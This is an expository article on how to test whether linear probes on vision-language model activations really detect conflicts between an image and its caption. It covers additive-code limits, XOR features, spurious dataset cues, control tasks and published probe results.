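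This limits accuracy for any number of colours. In a fully crossed set, every picture colour appears equally often with every caption colour. Let M be the share of matching pairs that the probe gets right and N the share of mismatched pairs. For any two colours, the probe gets at most three of the four picture-caption pairs right. Averaging over all choices of two colours gives 2M + 2N ≤ 3, so the balanced accuracy, (M + N)/2, is at most 75%.

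A simple probe reaches the limit. Number the colours from 1 to 8, score each pair by the image colour's number minus the caption colour's number, and report a conflict if the result is above 0.5. All the matching pairs score 0 and are right. Of the mismatched pairs, the half with the larger number in the image are right. The balanced accuracy is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%, although the probe has only subtracted one number from another. The baseline for a conflict probe on a fully crossed set is therefore 75%, and not the 50% that one would get by guessing. (These figures are for balanced accuracy, because 56 of the 64 combinations of eight colours are mismatched.)

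Logistic regression will not necessarily find this solution. On an additive code, the average logit is the same for matching and mismatched pairs. If the two classes have equal weight, no additive score can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant output of 0.5, because the loss is convex. Logistic regression therefore has zero usable information, even if the activation contains the full bit. In practice, small imbalances in the training sample will determine which rule the probe learns, and its balanced accuracy could fall anywhere between 25% and 75%. The 75% is a cautious baseline because no linear rule could exceed it.

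Differences in shape, size and position do not raise the limit if they vary in the same way under every caption and also enter the activation additively. Other changes to the test do matter:

- AUC has a different baseline. With two colours, an additive score always has an AUC of exactly 50%. With eight, it can reach at least 62.5%, for example if f and g both assign the values 3, 9, 27 and so on to the colours.
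- Consistent pairs that are easy to recognise raise the limit. Nguyen and colleagues include some captions with no colour word, which a probe can identify from the caption alone. If half the consistent pairs were of this kind and the rest were matching pairs, the limit with eight colours would be about 82%.

### How a mismatch can become decodable as a by-product

If a probe scores well above 75% on a fully crossed set, the activations are not a purely additive code, which means the model has combined the two colours nonlinearly. Very little nonlinearity is needed to produce such a score, so the score alone does not show that the model detects the conflict.

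Suppose there are only two colours. Let x be 1 if the picture is blue and 0 if it is red, and let y be the same for the caption. The pair is inconsistent when exactly one of x and y is 1, which logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. A single ReLU unit is enough to compute it, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

XOR(x, y) = x + y − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

The unit outputs 1 only if both inputs are blue. The formula then gives 1 − 0 = 1 if one input is blue, 2 − 2 = 0 if both are, and 0 if neither is. Once the model adds this unit's output to the activation, a linear probe can classify every pair correctly, up from at most 75%.

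A model could learn a unit that is active only when the picture is blue and the caption agrees. "Blue" is then very likely the right answer, so the unit could serve to raise that word's logit rather than to detect conflicts. With eight colours, eight such units would make every mismatch decodable, since a pair is inconsistent exactly when none of them is active. The probe would then be detecting the absence of agreement, which the model might not use.

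Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found something similar in a trained network. He trained a one-layer ReLU network with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, so that a linear readout could recover the AND of every pair of inputs. Nothing in the task called for XOR. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes with roughly these outputs, ignoring the other inputs:

| Inputs | Class A | Class B1 | Class B2 | Class C |
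|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B1 − B2) gives AND. Other weights on the same neurons give any other function of the two inputs, such as 6.67(B1 + B2 − 2C) for XOR. In a forum post on the same network, *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, Newgas argues that XOR will be readable whenever a model needs some logical function of two features, whether or not XOR is useful. It may also be readable for unrelated features, because the network spreads each calculation over all its neurons to average out errors.

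He also notes that reading XOR requires larger weights than reading one of the inputs. In the table above, the first input is 4A + 2.67·B1 − 4·B2 − 2.67·C. With one neuron in each class, the squared weights sum to 46 for this readout and to 267 for XOR, so an L2 penalty on the XOR readout is nearly six times as large. If both fit the training labels, a penalised probe will tend to learn the input rather than XOR.

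### The dispute over XORs in language models

In 2024, Sam Marks's forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* started a dispute about whether this happens in real language models. Rohin Shah had suggested that a model that linearly represents two features will often linearly represent their XOR too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this claim was absurd and set out to disprove it.

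He gave LLaMA-2-13B, a text-only model, statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some of them negated with "not". He began half with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", then trained linear probes on the activation at the final full stop. The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" has no natural meaning, but a probe could decode it almost perfectly. The same was true of every other pair of features he tried. When he shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than 75%, the limit for an additive code. The signal therefore depended on something the model had learned, and passing inputs through a large random network was not enough to produce it.

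In the replies, people proposed several explanations:

- Shah thought that some XORs might be useful (combining a feature with "not" often changes a sentence's meaning) and that others might arise incidentally. He expected the effect to fade for XORs of three or more features.
- Another commenter suggested interference. If the same attention heads carry both features, each feature will look slightly different when the other is present. A systematic difference of this kind is enough for a probe.
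- A third commenter passed artificial data through random ReLU networks and found that XORs became decodable only if the inputs contained many copies of each feature. He noted that features in transformers are often redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough.

Other evidence goes against the general claim. One commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model, with the Alice label and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe never exceeded 75%. The commenter had low confidence in the result and said the setting was not exactly comparable. Another reply reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR accuracy was above 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

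In an older example, researchers trained a transformer on the moves of Othello games and looked for the state of the board in its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that linear probes had high error rates when the labels were "black" and "white", but succeeded when the labels were relative to the player whose turn it was. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, so "black" is an XOR-type combination of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. The model represented ownership linearly, and presumably the turn as well, but their combination was hard to decode linearly. A linear probe may therefore fail simply because the experimenter chose the wrong labels.

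Marks worried that XORs could make probes in general unreliable on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for true statements using only statements that begin with "Alice:". On those statements, "true" and "true XOR begins with Bob" are the same, but they are opposites on statements that begin with "Bob:". If the model represented both equally strongly, the probe's accuracy should fall to about 50% on the Bob statements. In fact, the probe transferred well. Marks's plots suggest this was because the activations varied much more with the basic features than with their XORs. That fits Newgas's point about weights, but Marks did not think anyone had adequately explained why the basic features should be stronger.

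The strongest version of the claim, that every XOR of every set of features is linearly readable, is mathematically impossible for large models. A reply to the post used a theorem by Forster to show that this would require at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for n features. An activation with 3,584 coordinates could therefore support all the XORs of at most 23 features. The result does not rule out linearly reading XORs of two features, which are the ones that matter for image-text conflicts.

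Most of this evidence comes from informal experiments on text models, so it doesn't measure how often XORs appear in VLMs. But it is enough to show that probe accuracy above 75% doesn't by itself mean the model detects conflict. The XOR of "the picture is blue" and "the caption says blue" could be decodable for the same reasons as the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

### Evidence for a general mismatch feature

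A general mismatch feature would respond to disagreement whatever the colours were. If the model has only agreement units for particular colours, training a probe on red, blue and green would not push its weight on the yellow unit toward the right value. A held-out-label test measures how well the probe does on colours absent from training, so success would be evidence for a general feature.

A comparison with arbitrary pairings would help too. An experimenter could choose a random rule that pairs each of the eight picture colours with a different caption colour, using each caption colour once, so that a red picture goes with the caption "green" and a blue picture with "pink". Pairs that follow the rule would be labelled 0 and pairs that break it 1, and a probe would be trained as for conflicts. There are 14,833 such rules, enough to sample a few hundred. The proof of the 75% limit applies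 to each of them, because swapping the names of the caption colours doesn't affect it. If probes decoded these rules as well as they decoded real conflicts, the activations would just mix the two colours in enough ways to make many relations decodable. If real conflicts were much easier to decode, the activations would encode agreement specifically.

When a task requires a relation between inputs, a network can represent it in a single neuron. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Rule 150, in which each new cell is the XOR of three neighbouring cells. In one model, a neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. Removing that layer reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. A VLM answering questions about colours does not as clearly need to compute whether its inputs disagree.

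Even a signal that passed both tests could be a by-product. Transformers typically rescale each activation to a standard length before the attention and MLP parts read it, and the rescaling is nonlinear. Suppose that a colour a adds the vector c + d_a to the activation, whether it comes from the picture or the caption. Here c is common to all colours, d_a is specific to one, and all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The sums are then:

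- for a consistent pair, 2c + 2d_a, which has length √8, so its component along c after rescaling to length 1 is 2/√8 ≈ 0.71;
- for an inconsistent pair, 2c + d_a + d_b, which has length √6, so the same component is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82.

A probe that reads only the direction c would separate every consistent pair from every inconsistent one. It would work on new colours but be of little use for arbitrary pairings, since all the pairs that follow such a rule are mismatches. However, no part of the model would have learned to compare the picture with the caption. To find out whether the rest of the model responds to the difference, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's answer changes.

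## Ruling out spurious correlations

A probe can separate inconsistent pairs from consistent ones without using any information about conflict if the dataset contains a spurious cue. This is a feature that correlates with the conflict label for a reason other than the conflict itself, such as a word that appears only in false captions. Most of these cues come from how the experimenter builds the pairs, and the coloured shapes show how easily they arise.

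### Breaking the coloured-shape task

Suppose every conflict caption names a wrong colour, as in "an image of a red circle", and every consistent caption is "an image of a circle". A probe that detects colour words would score 100%, even with the images removed.

Including consistent captions that name the right colour weakens this shortcut. If half the samples are conflicts, a quarter have captions without a colour and a quarter have captions with the matching colour, a probe that detects colour words scores 75%. A probe that detects two different colours, one in the picture and one in the caption, still scores 100%. This is close to detecting a conflict, but it fails when the caption's colour belongs to another shape. For example, if the picture shows a blue circle and the caption is "an image of a red square", two colours appear, but the caption doesn't answer "What colour is the circle?"

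Now let half the samples be conflicts and split the rest equally between captions with no colour, captions with the matching colour, and captions that give a different colour to another shape. (The proportions are illustrative.) Four rules for reporting a conflict would then have these accuracies:

| Report a conflict if... | Conflict | No colour | Matching colour | Another shape's colour | Overall |
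|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a colour word is present | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| two different colours appear | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| the caption gives a colour for the shape in the question | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| the caption gives that shape a colour it does not have | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the rules score 83% overall, although one compares the picture with the caption and the other ignores the picture. Only the accuracy on each type of sample distinguishes them, so experimenters should report it.

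Nguyen and colleagues list three design choices for their probe, which correspond to these steps. They include consistent captions, some with no colour and some with the matching colour, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting a colour word. They include captions that give a colour to a different shape, so it cannot succeed by flagging every sample with several colours. And they use different colours for training and testing, so it cannot succeed by memorising particular colours. All three are necessary, since detecting a colour word works just as well on unseen colours as on familiar ones. However, they report accuracy over all samples combined, which could hide a failure on one type.

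### Balancing the colours

The colours can also correlate with the label. If "red" appears more often in false captions than in true ones, the word predicts a conflict.

A fully crossed set avoids this, but only 8 of the 64 combinations of picture and caption colour match, so a probe that always predicts a conflict would be right 87.5% of the time. Counting each match seven times balances the labels, because 8 × 7 = 56, the number of mismatches. Among the blue pictures, for instance, the one match has a weight of 7 and the seven mismatches have a weight of 1 each, so each label has half the weight. The same is true of every other picture colour and every caption colour, so neither colour alone predicts the label.

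Nguyen and colleagues built 5,600 conflicts, with 20 pictures for each mismatch. Balancing them would take 5,600 pictures with matching captions, or 140 for each of the 40 coloured shapes. New pictures are better than seven copies of the same 20, because copies can end up in both the training and test sets.

With k colours, each match needs a weight of k − 1, so splitting the colours between training and testing changes the weight. Matches need a weight of 4 for five training colours and 2 for three test colours. Keeping the weight of 7 in training would put 64% of the weight on consistent pairs, which rewards a probe for always answering "consistent".

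Misinformation researchers use a similar method for real photographs. In *VERITE* (2023), a benchmark of misleading image-caption pairs, each image appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, and each caption appears once with its own image and once with an image from another context. Classifiers that used both inputs were on average 28% more accurate than text-only classifiers and 43% more accurate than image-only ones.

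### What one input gives away

To check whether a dataset is balanced, an experimenter can train one classifier on the captions alone and another on the images alone. If either does better than chance, the label can be partly predicted without comparing the image and caption.

A text-only score near chance is weak evidence that text alone cannot solve the task, unless several kinds of classifier agree. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, changed one word in captions of photographs, such as "dog" to "cat", and asked models to tell the altered captions from the originals. Their text-only network scored 55.6%, and they concluded that language cues alone were not enough for the task. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, then trained a small network on only the list of words in each caption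 and reached 89.3%. The image alone gave 50%. In 96.6% of cases, the word that most influenced the text-only classifier was the altered word, presumably because some words appeared more often as errors than as true descriptions. Text-only methods can also outperform multimodal ones on COSMOS, another benchmark of misleading captions, as *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) notes.

Photographs used for conflict probes can have the same weakness. Hua and colleagues drew each false label uniformly from the other classes. In a dataset with classes of unequal size, such as Pascal VOC, the caption alone then helps predict whether a pair is consistent. If one of 20 classes accounts for 20% of the photographs, it will appear in 20% of the consistent captions but in only about 4% of the inconsistent ones (80% divided among 19 classes). With equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent pairs, a caption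 naming that class is consistent 83% of the time. This cue cannot explain their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classes are equal in size.

Single-input baselines also miss cues that work only in combination. On a balanced crossed set, a caption-only score and a picture-only score are each at chance, but their sum can reach the 75% limit for additive codes. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, propose a test for this. They take a classifier's score f(t, v) for text t and image v, and replace it with the closest possible sum of a text score and an image score:

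additive score = (average of f over all images, with this text) + (average of f over all texts, with this image) − (overall average)

For example, suppose a conflict probe gives these logits, where a positive number means "conflict":

| | Caption "blue" | Caption "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue picture | −2 | 3 |
| Red picture | 1 | −2 |

The probe classifies all four pairs correctly. Its scores average 0.5 for the blue picture and −0.5 for the red one, −0.5 for the caption "blue" and 0.5 for the caption "red", and 0 overall. Adding the picture and caption averages gives scores of 0 and 1 for the blue picture and −1 and 0 for the red one. Using these additive scores misses the conflict between the red picture and the caption "blue", so accuracy falls to 75%. The probe's original score must have depended on the combination of picture and caption.

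Hessel and Lee tested the effect of removing interactions between inputs. On an artificial task in which the label depended on the product of two inputs, a neural network scored 99.0% with the interaction and 53.8% without it. On seven tasks that used social media posts, removing the interaction between image and text often made little or no difference, even for models that could compare the two. A large drop does not show which interaction caused it, because the arbitrary XORs that probes found in language models would also cause one.

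### Testing on unseen labels

A held-out-label test rules out memorised colour pairs as the explanation for a probe's accuracy only if the new colours differ enough from those in training. A probe trained on red and tested on pink may apply what it memorised about red, because the model's activations for the two colours are probably similar.

Hua and colleagues ran such a test on their photographs. They divided the object classes into three groups, trained the probe on pairs with labels from two of the groups, and repeated this for each choice of two groups. They then tested it on pairs where both labels were familiar, both were new, or one was familiar and the other new. In early layers, accuracy on the mixed pairs was 0%. All mixed pairs are inconsistent, so a probe that always answers "consistent" scores 0% on them and one that always answers "inconsistent" scores 100%. Accuracy on these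 pairs therefore depends on the probe's bias toward one answer as well as its ability to detect a mismatch.

Eight colours allow only a small version of this test. With five for training and three for testing, 30 of the 64 combinations pair a training colour with a test colour, and the test set has only six mismatched combinations. Thousands of pictures of those six would give a precise accuracy for them, but not a good estimate for new colours in general. Repeating the test for all 56 ways of choosing the three test colours would help.

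The test does not exclude cues that false captions share across all colours. If every false caption has an odd sentence structure, a probe can detect that structure whatever the colour. An experimenter can introduce such a cue by accident when editing true captions. For example, replacing "blue" with "orange" in "an image of a blue circle" produces "a orange circle", and the probe could learn to detect the grammatical error.

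### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Some experimenters train a second probe after randomly shuffling the labels. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, did this for eight VLMs, training small neural networks on the activations to predict answers to questions about simple geometric scenes. For Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o, the probes trained on the real labels were nearly perfect on many types of question and did much better than those trained on shuffled labels. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the difference was small, though usually statistically significant.

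Shuffling the labels mainly catches mistakes in the procedure. If a shuffled probe does better than chance on unseen data, the test labels have probably leaked into training. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied small networks trained on sequence tasks, shuffled probes stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on one two-label task, as they should, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. But shuffling breaks the link between the label and every cue, so a probe that relies on a spurious cue can also beat its shuffled version. The colour-word probe that scores 100% on the badly designed dataset would do so by 50 points.

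Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a harder comparison for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, in training and in testing. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on real tags was no better evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because it could have reached a similar score by memorising words.

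For coloured shapes, the control task gives each of the 64 combinations of picture colour and caption colour a random label, which every picture with that combination shares. A probe that scores 98% on real conflicts and 95% on the control task may have memorised the combinations, but memorisation is a poor explanation if the control score is only 60%. The experimenter has to test both tasks on combinations that appeared in training, because no probe can predict a random label for a combination it hasn't seen.

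Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to make probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help. Weight decay, smaller hidden layers and lower-rank weight matrices could help. For part-of-speech probes, so could training on fewer examples, because the real rule took fewer examples to learn than the random tags. A two-class linear probe has only one weight vector, so of these methods, only weight decay and less training data apply to conflict probes.

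*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind selectivity. Its probe scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would therefore rank it as the worst of the probes compared, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Even with random labels, accuracy on the control task can come partly from the activations, because activations that make each word easy to recognise help the probe learn that word's label. Similarly, a model might represent mismatch in general and also make every colour combination easy to identify. A conflict probe would then have low selectivity even though the signal is real. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects how hard the labels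 are to learn as well as how accurately the probe predicts them, and it doesn't require tuning the probes for selectivity.

Experimenters can also design control tasks around a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this because a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicted its label. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control in all 50 cases at the main layers of interest, so position alone did not explain their accuracy. When probing for conflicts between image and text, an experimenter could shuffle the labels among samples with the same caption and question. This preserves any correlation between the text and the label but removes the label's relation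 to the picture.

### Untrained networks and the embedding layer

If a probe does equally well on a network with random weights, its accuracy does not depend on anything the network learned. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose context-processing layers were untrained:

| Activations | Accuracy of linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
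| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but it has more difficulty memorising words, so it must be relying more on what ELMo learned from context. The layer with the highest accuracy also doesn't have the highest selectivity. A conflict probe's accuracy may similarly peak at some layer only because the colour combinations are easiest to recognise there.

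For a VLM, the experimenter must choose which part to randomise. With a random vision encoder, the network might fail to represent the colours, which would make it too easy for the trained model to do better. Randomising only the language model is more informative because the colour information still reaches it. Even if the probe does better on the trained model, the model may have learned to combine colour information usefully without learning to detect conflicts.

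Another baseline trains the probe on the vectors that enter the language model's first layer. Caption tokens do not yet carry information about the picture, nor image tokens about the caption, so a probe on either type of token alone should perform at chance on a balanced set. If the experimenter averages the vectors over all tokens, the result is an additive code, on which a linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy.

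A higher score would reveal a flaw in the dataset, because the vectors already contain a lot of information that a probe could exploit. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) took 1,000 questions with irrelevant images attached and averaged each image's vectors as they entered the language model. Across 13 models, linear probes identified the image's category from these averages with a median accuracy of 76.4%. If some categories appeared more often in conflicts, a conflict probe could use this before the language model had processed anything. Passing the test rules out only cues that are available this early. It would miss a count of the colour words in the prompt, for instance, because the model would need at least one layer to compute it.

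### Wording, relatedness and uncertainty

A probe trained with only one caption template may learn a signal specific to that wording. Hua and colleagues used six templates for most of their datasets, ranging from "This is an image of a" to "A", each followed by the class. Mixing templates in the training set makes the probe less likely to rely on one of them, but testing on templates absent from training is a stronger check. In their later work on source monitoring, Hua and colleagues also varied the order of the inputs, putting the image first in half the tests and the text first in the other half, except for InstructBLIP, whose order is fixed. They were measuring the models' answers, but the same precaution would suit a probe. Varying the template and the order does not rule out a cue that appears in all of them.

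With longer captions, a mismatched caption may be unrelated to the image rather than in conflict with it. To make sure that their mismatched captions were wrong, Hua and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each one with the image's five true captions, and kept only those with a similarity below 0.2. A conflict probe trained on such pairs could succeed by detecting that a caption about surfing has nothing to do with a picture of a kitchen, even though the two don't give incompatible answers to the same question.

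An external image-text similarity score can help test whether the probe detects only how related the image and text are in general. A model such as CLIP, which rates how well a caption fits an image, scores every pair. If the score alone predicts the label, the experimenter can compare consistent and inconsistent pairs with similar scores and check whether the probe still separates them. This controls for general relatedness, but it may also remove part of the conflict signal, because a good similarity score should fall when the caption names the wrong colour.

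The probe might also detect the model's uncertainty about its answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the probe's estimated probability of conflict was high when the model was uncertain whether to give the picture's answer or the caption's. A model can be uncertain without a conflict, for example when a circle is bluish purple and the caption doesn't mention its colour. If the probe flags this example too, it is detecting uncertainty.

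To separate conflict from uncertainty, an experimenter could group the samples by the gap between the probabilities of the model's two likeliest answers, then compare consistent and inconsistent pairs within each group. Nguyen and colleagues measured the gap between the picture's answer and the caption's, which does not work for consistent pairs because the two answers are the same. If conflict makes the model uncertain, however, matching on uncertainty will select the inconsistent pairs that affected the model least and consistent pairs that are unusually hard. Lower probe accuracy after matching could therefore mean that the probe was detecting uncertainty, or that the remaining examples are atypical.

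### A text baseline for mirages

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) applied several of these ideas to a different target. A VLM produces a mirage when it answers a question about an image as if it had seen one, although none was provided. They studied whether similar behaviour occurs when there is an image. A model may answer without using the image even when the image and the question fit together perfectly, so this behaviour is not a conflict between image and text. A mirage probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence about conflict detection, but the design is useful for studying both problems.

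They ran each question with and without its image and compared the responses. They labelled the response with the image as mirage-like if both answers were the same and the wording was similar (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts), and as non-mirage-like if the model said it could not answer when the image was removed. They dropped the ambiguous cases. The label is only a proxy, because a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

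Mirage-like and non-mirage-like responses could differ in topic or style, so the researchers built matched pairs. They used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each question four times. If the five versions of a question on the same image produced both kinds of response, the researchers kept one of each as a pair. They trained probes on these pairs and, for comparison, on a larger set of all labelled examples, limited to one of each kind per question.

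The text baseline was a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how often each word and pair of neighbouring words appears in the two kinds of response and combines these frequencies into a prediction. The table compares its accuracy (in per cent) with that of a linear probe on the residual stream, for two models (Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct) and three benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Matched pairs, probe | Matched pairs, words only | All examples, probe | All examples, words only |
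|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 | 65.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 | 63.2 | 79.6 |

On the full set, counting words works better than the probe in every row. Using matched pairs reverses this, mostly because it makes the words much less informative. For example, in Qwen's mirage-like responses to MedXpertQA, phrases that refer to the image were 32 percentage points rarer in the full set but only 4 points rarer in the matched pairs.

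The linear probes trained on pairs beat Naive Bayes for every combination of model, benchmark and site except one, though Ben-Levi and colleagues state that they did so for all of them. The probe on Ovis's MLP outputs scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the baseline's 66.7%, but that dataset has only 18 paired samples, so neither number is very reliable. The selection of attention heads is a bigger concern. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried every head in every layer and reported the best test accuracy, with no similar selection for Naive Bayes, which may explain some of the probes' advantage for attention.

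The baseline also uses only the presence of words and word pairs. The researchers conclude that it rules out surface lexical confounds, but the probes use activations averaged over the response, and these averages could also reflect its length, word order and meaning. A stronger text classifier might close part of the gap between the baseline and the probes, as happened with the altered photo captions.

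A linear probe on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 98.3% in one case. This result is harder to interpret because the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so the probe may be recovering the labelling rule.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it builds a false representation of an image and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the log-probability of the correct answer given the question with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the question raised the correct answer's log-probability by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD. The probes trained on pairs generally did best on VQA-RAD, which fits the idea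 that its mirages are mainly of the false-image kind. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not intervene on the activations to test it.

### What each control leaves open

| Control | Cue it excludes | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Several types of consistent caption, with accuracy for each | The presence of a colour word, or of two different colours | Other cues within one type |
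| Crossed and weighted colours | The picture's colour alone, or the caption's alone | The two colours added together can reach 75% |
| Text-only and image-only baselines | Cues in a single input | A weak classifier can miss them |
| Closest additive score | Any sum of a picture cue and a caption cue | The interaction may be something other than conflict |
| Held-out labels | Memorised colours, classes and pairs | Cues that all labels share; similar or too few test labels |
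| Shuffled labels | Leaks in the procedure | Every spurious cue in the data |
| Control task and selectivity | Memorised combinations | The activations may make combinations easy to recognise as well as encoding conflict |
| Untrained network | Effects of the architecture alone | Training may have added something other than conflict detection |
| Embedding layer | Cues available before the language model's first layer | Cues that take a few layers to compute |
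| Varied templates and input order | One particular wording or position | Cues common to all templates and orders |
| External similarity score | General relatedness of image and text | Matching may remove part of the conflict signal |
| Matching on answer uncertainty | Hesitation between two answers | The matched samples may be atypical |
| Paraphrased pairs with a words-only baseline | Topic and vocabulary | Length, word order and meaning |

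## What probes find when a caption contradicts an image

In two studies from 2025, researchers trained linear probes to detect false captions. Nguyen and colleagues used the coloured shapes and one model, and Hua and colleagues used photographs and four models, all with about 7 billion parameters. Both groups found that by the middle layers a probe could tell inconsistent pairs from consistent ones, even for colours or objects absent from its training data. Their results for the last layers appear to differ, though much of the difference may come from how they set up the tests.

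### Coloured shapes

Each picture is 256 pixels square and shows one shape at a random place and size, in black, grey, red, blue, green, yellow, purple or pink. The captions for each coloured shape each name one wrong colour, covering all seven. Nguyen and colleagues ran LLaVA-OneVision-7B on these mismatched pairs and on consistent ones, then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on the last token's activation at each layer, with separate probes for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

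Accuracy was high at all three sites from layer 10 of 28 onward, but it fell for the attention output in the last few layers.

It is unclear how high the "high" accuracies were. Nguyen and colleagues, who presented the work at an ICML workshop, plot them as curves and give no numbers in the text. They also don't state how many colours they held out or what share of the test samples were conflicts, so the score for a constant guess is unknown. With the illustrative mix of captions in the previous section, a probe could score 83% by ignoring the picture. An accuracy near 100% would rule out that shortcut, but one of 85% would not.

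### Photographs with false captions

Hua and colleagues built their pairs from five existing datasets. They limited Pascal VOC to photographs with a single labelled object and CUB to photographs of birds with a single primary colour.

| Dataset | The caption gives | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | an object or animal | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | an object or animal | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
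| ImageNet100 | an object or animal | 100 | 130,000 | 5,000 |
| Pascal VOC | an object or animal | 20 | 2,470 | 2,486 |
| CUB-Color | the colour of a bird | 15 | 2,719 | 2,582 |

Hua and colleagues wanted to know why models get worse at reporting one input when the other contradicts it. Qwen2.5-VL correctly named what was in the picture for 91.7% of the inconsistent pairs from Pascal VOC, but for only 34.5% from CIFAR-10 and 31.4% from CIFAR-100. In most errors, across models and datasets, the model gave the other input's class. The model might fail to encode one of the inputs, or it might encode both but not register that they disagree. The researchers tested each explanation with a different kind of probe.

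For the first, they trained one probe to recover the picture's class and another to recover the caption's. They used only inconsistent pairs, because in a consistent pair the caption also reveals the picture's class. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the early layers in all four models, whether the question was about the picture or the caption.

The prompt makes the picture's class somewhat easier to recover. After the question, it lists five options, which always include the picture's class and the caption's class. In an inconsistent pair, the picture's class must be one of the four options that the caption does not name. Someone who read the prompt without seeing the picture could guess the class correctly 25% of the time, compared with 1% for a blind guess among 100 classes. A linear probe could do the same by adding up the options and subtracting the caption's class,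 if the last token carried information about the words in the prompt. The fair baseline for the picture probe is therefore at least 25%. The list of options could explain some of the accuracy in early layers, before much information about the picture has reached the last token, but it does not explain accuracy near the ceiling.

Hua and colleagues tested whether the models encode the conflict by training "consistency probes" on consistent and inconsistent image-caption pairs, with one probe for questions about the image and one for questions about the caption. On Pascal VOC, accuracy rose steadily through the layers of every model and approached 100% in the final layers. It also came close to 100% on all the other datasets except CUB-Color.

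The list of options could also help a probe, but only slightly. Suppose one of 20 classes accounts for a fifth of the photographs, and the experimenter picks the remaining options at random. When the caption names another class, the common class will be among the options for about 34% of inconsistent pairs and 21% of consistent ones, because it is often the picture's class in an inconsistent pair. A probe could use this difference on Pascal VOC, where the classes differ in size. The cue is far too weak to produce an accuracy near 100%, and it does not exist in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

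These results count against both explanations. On CIFAR-10, Qwen2.5-VL answered incorrectly about the image in nearly two-thirds of cases, yet a probe could identify almost every inconsistent image-caption pair from the model's activations. Hua and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in specific attention heads and in how strongly the activations reflect each input.

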